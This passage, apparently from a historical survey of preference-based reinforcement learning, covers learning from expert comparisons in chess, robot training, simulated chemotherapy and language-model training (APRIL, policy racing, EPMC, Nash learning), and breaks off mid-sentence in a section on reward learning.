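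A program made the comparisons in both experiments, and a person could hardly have made so many. Four doses form six pairs, and simulating ten comparisons for each pair gives 60 per state. Even with one state per patient, 1,000 patients would require 60,000 comparisons in every round of policy iteration. INRIA's limit for a whole task was a couple of hundred comparisons. The framework can in principle use human judgments, but the algorithm was designed for comparisons that a program can produce easily.

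The authors wanted to stop relying on roll-outs, and they named what was missing. Standard reinforcement learning has the *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ · E V(s′) ]

where s′ is the next state. If the learner discovers that s′ is valuable, it can immediately raise its estimate for s, without simulating everything that happens afterwards. The value of the treasure spreads backwards through the treasure hunt in this way. The equation adds a reward to a value, and with a preference relation there is nothing to add. Knowing that action a is better than b in one state doesn't by itself reveal anything about the state before it. Fürnkranz and colleagues described a preference-based equivalent as the "key missing link" to a version of Q-learning that would work from preferences.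 They also left open when preferences between single actions are enough to recover the best overall policy.

Theorists were still working on related questions in 2023, when Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup noted in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* that existing guarantees for preference-based learning assumed a hidden reward function. They proved that optimal policies can exist without one, and extended the Bellman equations to some preferences that no reward function can express.

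In one of their examples, which is close to the problem of the −60, some event is unacceptable, so any plan that might cause it ranks below every plan that cannot. Among the risky plans, only the probability of the event matters. No reward function can reproduce this ranking, because the other outcomes always affect the average reward, however large the penalty. Yet the ranking satisfies a condition that the paper calls *consistency*: if plan B is at least as good as plan A, it remains so when both are mixed with the same third plan in the same proportion. The example covers the designer who wants an infinite penalty for death, but because it ranks every pair of plans, it does not cover the doctor who declines to choose between two treatments.

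### Learning from chess annotations

Fürnkranz and colleagues were already working on chess when the 2012 paper appeared, but their algorithm did not suit the game. The algorithm selects the states in which it compares actions, while an archive of annotated games contains only the positions that annotators commented on. Roll-outs are also unreliable in chess, at least when a weak policy plays them.

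Christian Wirth and Fürnkranz therefore learned a utility function instead, using a ranking SVM as the INRIA team had done. A chess program needs a numerical score for each position it considers, so preferences alone would have been of little use. They started with Cuckoo, a strong open-source program that scores a position as a weighted sum of 16 features, such as material, king safety and passed pawns. They kept the features and replaced the hand-tuned weights with learned ones.

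Wirth and Fürnkranz's first study, *First Steps Towards Learning from Game Annotations* (2012), used a commercial database of more than five million games, 86,767 of them annotated, many by grandmasters. The program looked for positions in which an annotator had marked at least two different moves. It played out each move, along with any continuation the annotator suggested, and then searched ahead for a quiet position, since a score taken halfway through an exchange of pieces means little. It recorded the position reached from the better-marked move as preferable to the other. This produced about 190,000 usable preferences, fewer than 0.2% of which directly contradicted each other.

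The program played better with the learned weights than with random ones, but worse than with its original weights. On the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, the original program scored 2,966, a version with random weights 2,332, and the learned versions between about 2,520 and 2,640. The original was more than 300 Elo points ahead of even the best learned version, so it would be expected to take over 85% of the points in a match between them.

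The learned weights predicted the annotators' preferred position in 65.1% of cases and Cuckoo's original weights did so in 66.2%, although the two sets of weights differed greatly in playing strength. Agreement with the annotators was evidently a poor measure of how well the program would play. A neural network reached 68.7%, but it was hard to build into the chess program, so its playing strength was not tested.

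In this first study, strength rose with the amount of data, which suggested that more annotations might close the gap. A later study added the marks for positions, which produced 5.05 million further preferences. The program compared positions only within the same game, because one annotator's "decisive advantage" may be another's "moderate advantage". *Preference Learning from Annotated Game Databases* (Wirth and Fürnkranz, 2014) summarises the results, and *On Learning From Game Annotations* (2015) is the full article.

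Position marks worked much better than move marks, but they were also far more numerous. Adding the move marks to the position marks did not help. Training on a tenth of the games gave nearly the same strength as training on all of them. The learned program was still weaker than the original.

Wirth and Fürnkranz noticed that the learned weights undervalued material, the most basic factor in chess. They suspected that annotators comment only on interesting positions, so the training data lacked positions in which one side is a queen down with no compensation. To test this, they took positions that an annotator had marked as decisive and removed a random piece, other than a pawn or king, from the losing side, which had to make that side's position even worse. These artificial preferences made the program stronger at every training set size, though still weaker than the original.

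The chess studies, unlike the pendulum and cancer experiments, used judgments made by people. A simulated expert compares any pair it is given, even when the answer is obvious, but human annotators choose what to comment on and leave out what every player already knows. Wirth and Fürnkranz concluded that a chess program would have to learn those basics in another way, such as by playing against itself.

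## Asking fewer questions of fallible experts at INRIA (2012–2014)

Wirth and Fürnkranz could only use the positions that chess annotators had commented on. In INRIA's method, the robot selects the demonstrations shown to the expert, so selecting them better can reduce the number of questions the expert has to answer. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag improved this selection in 2012. When they moved from simulation to a real robot in 2013, they also had to handle wrong answers from the expert.

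### Keeping every utility function that fits

The 2011 method fitted a single list of weights to the expert's ranking. With a few dozen answers and hundreds of clusters of sensor readings, countless other lists fit just as well. The ranking SVM gives unvisited clusters a weight of 0, but the expert might strongly like or dislike them, and a single list can't represent that uncertainty.

In *APRIL*, Akrour and colleagues therefore considered all the weight lists that agree with every answer so far, a set called the *version space*. Each new comparison divides this set in two, and the expert's answer eliminates one part. The question that cuts the set in half would be best for learning only the expert's taste, but the team wanted a good policy, and knowing how the expert would rank two bad policies doesn't help much with that.

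They borrowed a criterion from research on recommender systems, the *expected utility of selection* (EUS), which Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier had studied in 2010. Let u be the time shares of a candidate demonstration and u\* those of the best demonstration so far. Then

EUS(u) = E[ max(⟨w, u⟩, ⟨w, u\*⟩) ]

where the average runs over all weight lists w in the version space. The formula takes the larger of the two utilities because the robot keeps whichever behaviour the expert prefers. A failed attempt costs one question, and the robot still has u\*.

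Suppose a robot can tell three situations apart: open space, a wall close by, and a light in view. In its best demonstration it spent half its time in open space and half near a wall, so u\* = (0.5, 0.5, 0). The expert preferred this to an earlier run, (0.25, 0.75, 0). No demonstration has included the light. The robot is considering two candidates:

- A = (0.55, 0.45, 0), a slight variation on u\*
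- B = (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), which spends half its time in view of the light

To keep the arithmetic short, assume only two equally likely weight lists remain: (1, 0, 2), for an expert who likes the light, and (1, 0, −2), for one who dislikes it.

| Demonstration | Utility if the expert likes the light | Utility if not | Average utility | EUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u\* (best so far) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
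| A | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 1.25 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

B has the lowest average utility but the highest EUS, because its bad outcome counts as 0.5, the value of falling back on u\*. B is also the better question, because the expert would prefer A to u\* under both weight lists, so asking about A would eliminate neither, while asking about B would show whether the light is good. The 2011 utility function gives the light a weight of 0, so it would score B below A, and B would be shown only with the help of the diversity bonus.

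EUS measures only how good the demonstrated behaviours are. A more direct criterion would measure how good a policy the robot could find after the expert answers, but computing it means solving two full control problems for every pair of candidates. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that the two criteria have the same maximum if the answers contain no errors, so in that case EUS is just as good and takes less computation.

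### Two approximations

In practice, each cluster has a weight that can take any value, so no program can compute the average over the version space exactly. APRIL instead solves two ranking SVM problems for each candidate. It solves one as if the expert will prefer the candidate, which gives the weights w⁺, and the other as if the expert will prefer u\*, which gives w⁻.

The first approximation uses w⁺ and w⁻ to represent the two parts of the version space. Ideally each would be the average of its part, but a ranking SVM finds the centre of the largest ball that fits inside it. The second approximation estimates how likely each part is. Let F be the total that the ranking SVM minimises. In a roomy part of the version space, small weights satisfy all the constraints and F is low, while in a cramped part F is high. APRIL therefore uses 1/F in place of the probability:

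AEUS(u) = ⟨w⁺, u⟩ / F⁺ + ⟨w⁻, u\*⟩ / F⁻

If chance affects what a policy does, the program averages this score over several runs.

If all weight lists are allowed again in the example, candidate B gives w⁺ = (1.33, −2.67, 1.33) and w⁻ = (2.67, −1.33, −1.33). F is 5.33 in both cases, so the method treats the expert's two possible answers as equally likely, and B's score is (0.33 + 0.67) / 5.33 ≈ 0.19. Candidate A is so similar to u\* that separating the two by the required margin takes large weights or a large penalty. With C at 100, as in the team's experiments, F is 75 and 124 in the two cases, and A scores less than 0.01, so APRIL would demonstrate B.

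The team tested the approximations on an artificial problem with 1,000 fixed candidates and a hidden weight list of 10 to 100 dimensions. They compared AEUS with an estimate of EUS based on 10,000 sampled weight lists. AEUS found good candidates about as quickly, although the approximation got gradually worse in higher dimensions, where choosing at random also became more competitive. AEUS lacks EUS's guarantee that greedy choices are close to the best possible. In their 2017 experiment, OpenAI and DeepMind chose questions using a simpler signal, the disagreement within an ensemble of reward models.

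### Fifteen answers against a full demonstration

Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on the mountain car problem and on the chemotherapy model that the Darmstadt and Marburg group had used. The policies were neural networks with 37 weights for the car and 397 for the drug doses, and they averaged the results over 101 runs. A program simulated the expert's preferences. For the car, it ranked one attempt above another if it reached the top sooner or, if neither reached it, got closer.

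On both tasks, APRIL caught up with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) after about 15 comparisons. IRL took only seven iterations on the mountain car and two on the cancer task, but it began with a complete demonstration of the task, while APRIL received at most 15 bits of information. CMA-ES, a general-purpose evolution strategy, did not catch up on either task within the trials allowed.

The mountain car was a hard test for IRL because it had to use the robot's own clusters instead of its usual hand-picked features. Each run also stopped as soon as the car reached the top, so the goal never appeared in the description of a successful run. To favour success, IRL had to learn that every other situation was bad. The equal results on this task therefore come from a comparison with a handicapped version of IRL. IRL did not have these problems on the cancer task, where it needed only two iterations.

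On the cancer task, APRIL also did not use the Darmstadt and Marburg group's partial order. Its simulated expert added the tumour size and toxicity after twelve months and preferred the treatment with the lower total, so the two measures had equal weight and any two treatments could be compared. The team varied the randomness in the patient's response to the drug, but the expert's answers were always correct.

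### Modelling the expert's mistakes

APRIL treats every answer as correct. Because there are always far fewer answers than clusters, some weight lists will fit even a wrong answer, so the program cannot detect the mistake. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour and colleagues reported that errors could not be ignored once people were judging a real robot.

In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) explain that the expert is most likely to make mistakes at the start and end of training. The behaviours to compare are then almost the same quality, because early attempts all look equally bad and late ones are all nearly right. Wrong answers lead to worse demonstrations, which may discourage the expert and cause more wrong answers.

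The team's papers of 2013 and 2014 use the same error model. Let g be the gap between the true utilities of two demonstrations, and let δ be a threshold. If the gap is larger than δ, the expert always answers correctly. Below the threshold, the probability of a correct answer is

½ + g / (2δ)

so it falls steadily to a coin flip when the two demonstrations are equally good. The robot does not know δ, and assumes that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and an upper limit M. Averaging over these possibilities gives, for a gap smaller than M,

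P(correct) = ½ + (g / 2M) · (1 + ln(M / g))

Take a gap of 0.2 and a limit of 1. In 20% of cases δ is below 0.2 and the answer is certain to be correct. In the remaining 80% the answer is less reliable the higher δ is. The formula combines the two cases:

P(correct) = 0.5 + 0.1 · (1 + ln 5) ≈ 0.76

An answer that contradicts a weight list therefore no longer eliminates it. If the list implies a gap of 0.2 in the opposite direction, the answer multiplies the list's probability by 0.24, rather than the 0.76 that would apply if they agreed. This makes the odds against the list about three times worse, and one later answer in its favour, with the same gap, cancels the effect.

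The model draws a new threshold for every answer. With one fixed threshold, a single bad mistake could rule out a utility function that explained all the other answers. Redrawing the threshold slows learning but makes it more robust, and it allows for experts who change their minds or take turns. But the robot never learns how reliable a particular expert is, and the designer has to choose M in advance.

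In *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour and colleagues proved that mistakes in the next answer can lower the expected utility of selection by at most about M/20. The loss is largest at a utility gap of roughly 0.28 M, where mistakes are both common and large enough to matter. The robot can therefore choose its next question by assuming the answer will be correct, and allow for errors only when it updates its beliefs.

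### Turning the utility function into a reward

The new version replaced APRIL's two SVM problems with a large random sample of weight lists, each with a probability that the expert's answers raise or lower. It also changed the search for the next demonstration. If a demonstration is described by the time spent in each state, a state's weight acts as the reward for being there. Standard reinforcement learning can then find the best policy for any given weight list. The search works as follows:

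1. Draw a weight list at random according to the current probabilities, and find the best policy for it.
2. Collect all the weight lists under which this policy beats the best demonstration so far, and average them.
3. Find the best policy for that average.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the EUS stops rising.

The EUS never falls from one round to the next, but the search may stop at a local optimum, so the program restarts it from several random draws and keeps the best result.

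The robot could now plan its next demonstration by calculation instead of making dozens of trial runs. But planning requires knowing what each action does in each state, which the 2011 method did not require.

### Tests on the e-puck and the Nao

The 2013 experiments used a single e-puck with a small camera. It had to drive up to a stationary robot whose lights were on, as a first step towards robots that dock with each other. The team divided the camera's view into 16 states, one for each combination of five distances and three directions to the lights, and one for when nothing was in sight. They defined five actions by hand and gave the robot a table of what each action would do.

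After each demonstration of 80 time steps, the expert triggered the robot's front sensors to signal "better than the best so far" or its back sensors to signal "worse", and then returned the robot to the starting position. One version also let the expert use the side sensors to signal that neither attempt was better. In all five runs, the robot reached the goal after five answers.

The researchers themselves served as the experts, and they still made mistakes. In one run, the third answer was wrong. The weight for having nothing in sight became the largest, and the robot's policy got worse, but it recovered after one more answer. The team considered the task easy because the robot could reach the target without losing sight of it. The five runs show that the system can recover from a mistake, but they give little evidence of how it would perform with ordinary users, since the experts had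 invented the method.

A simulated grid world with 25 states proved harder. In the first version, only 75% of the runs had succeeded after 60 answers. The team blamed a sample of weight lists that was too small and a simulated expert that preferred whichever trajectory reached the goal first, regardless of whether the robot stayed there. A later version renewed the sample during training, used an expert that favored time spent in and near the goal, and needed about 30 answers. Because it made both changes at once, the experiments do not show which mattered more.

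*Programming by Feedback* added three tasks. One used the Nao, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall, which had to learn simple movements such as raising a hand. The robot used 1,000 random moves to estimate a table of what its actions did, instead of receiving a ready-made table as before.

| Task | Runs | Expert | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, 25 states | 21 | Simulated | 30 |
| Nao, 13 states | 5 | Not reported | 10 |
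| Nao, 20 states | 5 | Not reported | 24 |
| Pole on a cart | 48 | Simulated | 2 |
| Bicycle | 21 | Simulated | 15 |

The number of comparisons needed depended heavily on how the program described a demonstration. For the pole, it used nine features, each measuring how much time the pole spent near a certain angle and speed. The learner mostly had to discover that the feature closest to the upright position was the good one, which may explain why two answers were enough. Akrour and colleagues blamed the slow learning in the grid world on a description that did not show which states were neighbours.

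Reducing human effort also required more data. The pole-balancing program used 33,000 recorded moves to learn what its actions did. For the bicycle, the program trained its policy, a neural network with 210 weights, in a simulator. The team compared its results with those of Wilson and colleagues, whose 2012 method took about 15 queries for the pole and 20 for the bicycle. That method showed the expert short clips, which are easier to judge, but it needed prior knowledge of which starting points would be interesting.

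### Underestimating the expert

The team also used the grid world to test what happens when the robot misjudges how reliable its expert is. They gave the simulated expert and the robot separate values of M. With a higher value, the expert made more mistakes, while a higher value for the robot made it trust the answers less. Both values ranged from 0.25 to 1, and the robot's was never below the expert's.

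Performance depended mainly on how good the expert was. A robot that badly underestimated a good expert (0.25 for the expert, 1 for the robot) still learned faster than one that correctly judged a mediocre expert (0.5 for both). But the same expert made more mistakes when the robot underestimated it. The expert was a program that followed a fixed rule, but its task became harder because a robot that discounts the answers learns slowly and keeps demonstrating poor attempts that are hard to tell apart. When the robot trusted a good expert, better demonstrations led to more reliable answers, which led to better demonstrations. The team called this a "virtuous educational process".

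The team did not test a robot that overestimates the expert's reliability, and the formula suggests that this could be worse than underestimating it, which slows learning. Suppose the robot assumes a limit of 0.25, and the expert gives a wrong answer about two demonstrations whose true utilities differ by 0.3. The robot's model rules out such a mistake, so it assigns the true utility function a probability of zero, and no later answer can raise that probability.

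### Learning from runs that go wrong

INRIA also developed a method that needed no expert comparisons. Meunier, Deguchi and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Value Learning*, which appeared in *Preference Learning*, the proceedings of a 2012 workshop edited by Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier (2012). The method relies on Murphy's law, in the sense that a robot that starts in a good situation and acts carelessly will end up in a worse one. Each state in such a run is therefore preferable to the ones after it, and a ranking SVM can learn from these preferences. The team placed one robot behind another and had both drive straight ahead. Small mechanical differences made them drift apart, and the follower lost its leader after about 53 time steps on average. Eleven runs of 128 steps produced nearly 90,000 comparisons. The follower then had to pursue a leader that turned to avoid obstacles, and in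 about 40% of cases it kept up for more than 60 steps, or roughly half a minute. The team admitted that a programmer could easily have written a controller that did as well.

Mayeur, Akrour and Sebag (2014) obtained stronger results in simulation in a second paper, *Direct Value Learning*. Given a model of how a bicycle moves, their method used 20 randomly controlled runs of five steps each to learn to keep the bicycle upright for 30,000 steps in all 100 trials. On the mountain car, a single run that started at the top and rolled down was enough to beat SARSA, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, when friction was moderate. SARSA did better with very little friction, because a car that rolls down then keeps the speed it needs to climb back up, so its later states are not really worse. Sebag, Akrour and colleagues (2016) extended the method to swinging up a pendulum in *AIPOL* (Anti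 Imitation-based Policy Learning), and wrote that the expert must know "what can go wrong". The method replaces the expert's judgments with an assumption about the task, but someone still has to know the task well enough to choose runs for which the assumption holds.

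## Learning from comparisons without a utility function (2012–2014)

INRIA's utility functions placed every behaviour on one scale, but comparisons between policies may not be consistent with any single scale. Suppose policy A produces the better trajectory in 60% of comparisons with policy B, B does in 60% of comparisons with C, and C does in 60% of comparisons with A. Scores that matched these results would have to satisfy U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A), which is impossible.

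Such a cycle doesn't require a confused expert. Number nine trajectories from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and let each policy produce three of them with equal probability:

- A produces 2, 4 or 9
- B produces 1, 6 or 8
- C produces 3, 5 or 7

The expert ranks the trajectories consistently, but A beats B in five of the nine possible pairings, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. If the trajectory numbers were utilities, all three policies would be equal, with an average of 5. The cycle appears because a win rate does not measure how large each win is.

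In the 60% example, a learner could pick one of the three policies at random before each run. Against A, this mixture wins 50% of the time when it draws A, 40% when it draws B and 60% when it draws C, which averages to 50%. The same holds against B and C. No rival therefore beats the mixture more than half the time, whereas each single policy loses to one of the others 60% of the time.

In *Evolutionary Direct Policy Search Using a Preference-based Racing Algorithm* (2014), Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues proved that an unbeaten mixture exists under fairly mild conditions, mainly that small changes to a policy have small effects. They treated the problem as a game in which two players each choose a policy, and a player's payoff is the probability of winning the comparison minus the probability of losing it. The unbeaten mixture is a *Nash equilibrium* of this game, a strategy that neither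 player can improve on by switching. Germain Kreweras had proved the result for a finite number of options in 1961. To guarantee a single unbeaten policy, Busa-Fekete and colleagues needed a further condition, which they call "quite strong".

The paper's algorithm returns a single policy instead of searching for the mixture, so it needs a rule for ranking policies even when the preferences between them form a cycle.

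### Three ways to rank a cycle

Hüllermeier's group at Marburg worked on such rules with researchers in Szeged, Lille and Paris. Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2013), in *Top-k Selection based on Adaptive Sampling of Noisy Preferences*, studied three:

- *Copeland's ranking* counts how many rivals an option beats more often than it loses to them.
- *Sum of expectations* averages an option's win rates against all its rivals.
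- *Random walk* works like Google's PageRank, so a win against a strong rival counts for more than a win against a weak one.

They tried the rules on ten seasons of German football, using the eight teams that played in the top division throughout. Each pair met 20 times, and a draw counted as half a win for each team.

| Team | Copeland | Sum of expectations | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayern Munich | 1 | 1 | 1 |
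| VfB Stuttgart | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Borussia Dortmund | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Schalke 04 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Bayer Leverkusen | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The rules all give the same first place and the same bottom three, but each gives a different top three. Choosing a rule is therefore a value judgment, though a less visible one than setting a reward of −60.

For policies, the group chose Copeland's ranking because of its connection to the *Smith set*, the smallest group of options whose members all beat everything outside it. If three of ten options are in the Smith set, each of them beats at least seven others, while an option outside the set can beat at most six. Copeland's ranking therefore always puts the Smith set on top. In the cycle of A, B and C, all three policies are in the Smith set and tie with one win each. The ranking also depends on which policies are compared, so adding a fourth can change the order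 of the first two.

### Racing policies

The method builds on an evolution strategy that Heidrich-Meisner and Igel had used for ordinary reinforcement learning in 2009. In each generation, the strategy creates several new policies, keeps the best few and uses them to direct the next round of search. It needs only a ranking of the policies, which the original method obtained from rewards, so the Marburg group could obtain it from comparisons instead.

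The replacement is a *race*:

1. Run every policy still in the race once more.
2. Compare each of its trajectories so far with each trajectory of its rivals, and update the win rates.
3. Put a confidence interval around each win rate. If the whole interval lies above or below 50%, the pair is settled.
4. Select a policy once it is certain to finish among the best few, and discard it once that is impossible. Stop running policies that can no longer affect the result.
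5. Repeat until every place is decided or the policies reach a maximum number of runs.

The intervals come from *Hoeffding's inequality*, which limits how far an average of bounded random values is likely to stray from its true value. After n runs of each policy, the interval extends on either side of the observed win rate by

c = √( ln(2K²·N / δ) / 2n )

where K is the number of policies, N the maximum number of runs, and δ the accepted probability of a wrong selection. The factor K²·N is there because the race checks many pairs many times, and each check is another chance of error.

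The intervals shrink slowly. The 2014 experiments used seven policies per generation, δ = 0.2 and at most 100 runs per policy. With these values, c is still about 0.23 after 100 runs, so the race can settle only pairs in which one policy wins at least 73% of the comparisons. Confirming a 60% win rate would take more than 500 runs, and the race would leave the cycle of A, B and C undecided. The team used refinements that narrow the intervals somewhat, and suspected that so much certainty was unnecessary because later generations can correct a bad selection.

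Two policies with 100 runs each yield 10,000 possible comparisons between their runs. Seven policies form 21 pairs, so one generation could require up to 210,000 comparisons, far too many for a person. The next generation consists of new policies, and the old comparisons provide no information about them. In *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Wirth (2017) noted that most preference-based methods that worked without a model of the environment could not reuse their trajectories and therefore needed a great many. Busa-Fekete and colleagues proposed training a model to imitate the expert and answer some of the questions, which would reintroduce a learned model of the expert's preferences, though not necessarily a utility function.

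### The missing competitor in the cancer trial

The group tested policy racing on the simulated chemotherapy trial, using the same rule for comparing treatments as in 2012. It compared policy racing with constant and random doses, as before, and also with SARSA and the original evolutionary method, which both learned from the numerical reward with the −60.

Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, in *Preference-based Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, their paper for the 2013 Prague workshop, reported these death rates for simulated patients:

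| Method | Learns from | Deaths, 6 months | Deaths, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy racing | Comparisons | 20.9% | 71.1% |
| Preference-based policy iteration | Comparisons | 25.9% | 69.5% |
| Original evolutionary method | Rewards | 28.3% | 72.4% |
| SARSA | Rewards | 33.7% | 75.5% |
| Best constant dose | – | 31.8% | 76.6% |
| Random dose | – | 35.5% | 78.5% |

The comparison between policy racing and the original evolutionary method is the most informative, because the two search in the same way and differ mainly in their feedback. Over six months, about a quarter fewer patients died under policy racing, which learns from comparisons, but over twelve months the gap nearly disappeared. Policy racing also did well on tumour size and toxicity, and no competitor beat it on all three measures together.

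The 2014 paper repeated the trial with different settings and up to 10,000 training runs. SARSA learned fastest, but the preference-based methods kept more patients alive during the first 4,000 runs. In another version with a lower risk of death, the preference-based methods earned no more reward than constant or random doses, but patients survived more often than under any other method. Busa-Fekete and colleagues concluded that the reward did not express the real objective.

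These experiments support the case against the −60 much better than the 2012 experiment did. They also show a weakness of the comparison rule, which cannot rank two treatments if the patient dies under both. If 80% of patients die, at least 64% of the pairs are incomparable. The race counts each such pair as half a win for each policy, so it treats incomparable outcomes as equally good, whereas the 2012 framework kept those two judgments separate.

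### Working out which actions mattered

Preference-based policy iteration learned only about the first action of each trajectory. In 2013, Wirth and Fürnkranz at Darmstadt wanted to learn about many actions from one comparison, so they had to solve the credit assignment problem without a utility function.

Their first method appeared in October 2013 as *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for Learning from Preference-based Feedback*. It looks for states that both trajectories visited but in which the program took different actions. Suppose there are K of these, and in p of them the first trajectory took the better action. Before the expert answers, each state has an even chance of being one of the p. The method assumes that the first trajectory wins with probability p/K, so more good actions make a win more likely. If it does win, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each value of p:

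P(p | win) = (p/K) · C(K, p) / 2^(K−1)

where C(K, p) is the number of ways to choose p states out of K. Any particular state is one of the p with probability p/K. Multiplying the two and adding up over all values of p gives

P(the winner's action was better in this state) = (K + 1) / (2K)

If the trajectories share one state, the preferred trajectory's action there was certainly better. With two shared states, the probability that its action in a given one was better is 0.75, and with ten it is 0.55. A single comparison therefore provides less evidence about each action as the number of shared states grows. The formula also assumes that the program acts perfectly in the states that the trajectories do not share. In practice it follows its current best policy there, and the method attributes any resulting mistakes to the shared states.

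To obtain shared states, the program follows its current policy until it reaches a state it has already visited in this round, and then usually tries another action. This works if the program can divide the environment into a limited number of states and keep a table of them.

The second method, *EPMC* (2013), short for Every Visit Preference Monte Carlo, makes the stronger assumption that each step of a trajectory contributes about the same amount to its return. The number of remaining steps then indicates how much of the return is still to come. For example, in a pole-balancing task with a discount factor of 0.98, one run lasts 100 steps and another lasts 40, and the expert prefers the longer run. Both pass through the same state at step 20, with 80 and 20 steps left. From these lengths, the method estimates that the longer run's action in that state was worth about 1.5 times as much as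 the other run's action.

The expert doesn't say how much better the preferred run was, so the method assumes the smallest possible difference. Sometimes the lengths imply that the losing run took the better action in a shared state. This can happen if the preferred run reached that state ten steps before the end and the losing run reached it near the beginning. The method discards such estimates as probable errors.

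In his thesis, Wirth argues that the assumption fits many tasks, including navigation, planning, and games in which only the final result counts. It suits any task where the aim is to finish as soon as possible or keep going as long as possible, but not INRIA's example, where the expert dislikes a long run because of one brief collision. The designer also has to specify whether steps are rewarded or penalized, which is a small part of a reward function. Although EPMC stores only the relative values of actions, its calculation assumes that a hidden return exists.

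Wirth tested both methods on pole balancing, the mountain car and the acrobot, a two-part robot that has to swing itself up. A program compared trajectories by their discounted returns. The table shows how many comparisons each method needed between policy updates to learn reliably.

| Task | First method | EPMC |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 15 | 1 |
| Mountain car | 1 | 1 |
| Acrobot | 45 | 1 |

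Preference-based policy iteration would have needed at least 300 comparisons per update on these tasks. On the pole and the mountain car, it could complete only one update with the comparisons EPMC needed to finish learning. Wirth also found that updating the policy after every comparison worked better than collecting several first, as long as the method could learn from so few. EPMC learned somewhat more slowly than SARSA, which received the actual rewards, but its final policies were almost as good or better.

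All three tasks reward or penalise every step equally, so they fit EPMC's assumption exactly. Wirth also chose each method's settings by trying 1,000 combinations. This is easy with a simulated expert, but a person would have to answer a new set of questions for every combination.

### A distribution over policies at Oregon State

Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli at Oregon State University were working on the same problem in 2012. Their paper, *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, cited both founding papers of 2011, so the idea had reached the United States within about a year. They objected that INRIA's expert had to judge long trajectories, and had their own expert compare two short clips that started in the same state.

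They assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers the clip that looks more like it. The distance between two clips is the sum of the differences between their states and actions at each step. If d₁ and d₂ are the average distances of the two clips from what the target policy would do, the expert prefers the first with probability

P(first preferred) = Φ( (d₂ − d₁) / σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ sets how often the expert makes mistakes. With σ = 1 and distances of 2 and 3, the expert picks the closer clip 84% of the time. With equal distances, the choice is a coin flip.

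The learner doesn't know the target policy, so it starts with a probability distribution over all possible policies. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of every policy by the probability that an expert with that policy as the target would have given this answer. No formula describes the resulting distribution, so the learner draws a large sample of policies from it and uses the most probable one.

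This method also has no utility function, but unlike policy racing, it never discards an answer. Each answer raises the probability of some policies and lowers that of others, including policies the program has never run. Racing starts again with each generation because it has no model that connects one policy's results to another's.

Wilson and colleagues tested two ways of choosing questions. *Query by disagreement* draws two policies from the distribution and shows their clips if they differ enough. *Expected belief change* generates many candidate pairs and picks the one whose answer should change the distribution most, which takes about ten times as much computation. On the mountain car, the second method did as well with 50 questions as random questions did with more than 500. Random policies often behaved almost identically, so comparing them revealed little. On the acrobot, 25 random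 questions were enough, which left little room for improvement. The choice also made little difference on the bicycle, partly because all the clips started with the bicycle close to balance.

The experiments favoured the method because the simulated expert judged clips with the same distance measure that the learner assumed. A person might care about something else, such as whether the car gets out of the valley. The model also treats any departure from the target as a fault, so a clip showing a better solution than the expert's would lose the comparison. The method therefore gives up one of the main advantages of comparisons over demonstrations.

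### Unbeaten mixtures for language models

Busa-Fekete and colleagues proved that the Nash equilibrium exists but did not compute it. About a decade later, it became a training goal for language models. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to predict which of two responses to the same prompt people will prefer. The model does not score each response separately, so it can represent cyclic preferences. They then trained a language model towards a policy that no other policy beats, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and tested the method on summarising text.

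A mixture of policies is awkward for a robot or a doctor, who would have to choose a policy at random. Language models already choose their words at random, so a single model can represent the mixture. The training algorithm came from research on solving games, not from policy racing, but Munos and colleagues cited the policy-racing papers, Wilson and colleagues, and both founding papers of 2011 as earlier work on learning from preferences.

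*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), by Gokul Swamy and colleagues, simplified the training. Both players in the game have the same options, so one model can play against itself. The model produces several responses, and each response's reward is the share of the others it beats. This is the sum-of-expectations rule from the football example, applied to responses.

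In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences* (2025), Kaizhao Liu and colleagues examined how common cycles might be. Cycles can arise whenever a model learns from many people. If one person ranks three responses A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Liu and colleagues proved that if people's rankings are random, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of possible responses grows. Real rankings are not random, so cycles may be much rarer in practice. Liu and colleagues also proved that Nash training settles on a single response only if a majority prefers that response to every alternative. Otherwise, the trained model keeps giving a variety of responses.

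## Learning a reward function for standard reinforcement learning at Darmstadt (2014–2016)

Policy racing needed many comparisons because each one provided information about only two policies. A learned reward function can score policies that nobody has judged. From 2014, researchers at Darmstadt fitted such functions to feedback, then used reinforcement learning algorithms designed for ordinary rewards to train policies. This is the European work closest to how AI companies later trained language models.

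### Rating a robot's grasps

The first system used ratings instead of comparisons. In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) argued that a comparison provides only one bit of information. They cited a 1956 review by the psychologist George Miller, who found that people can convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits when they judge something that varies in one dimension. A rating would therefore be worth at most about four comparisons. Ratings can also show that one attempt was much better than another. But people rate inconsistently, so the group treated each rating as a true value plus random noise. They did not test ratings against comparisons.

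The designer chooses a few features to describe each run, such as the forces at a robot's fingertips. A *Gaussian process* then predicts the rating of an unrated run from the ratings of similar runs, and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. The similarity of two runs with features o and o′ is

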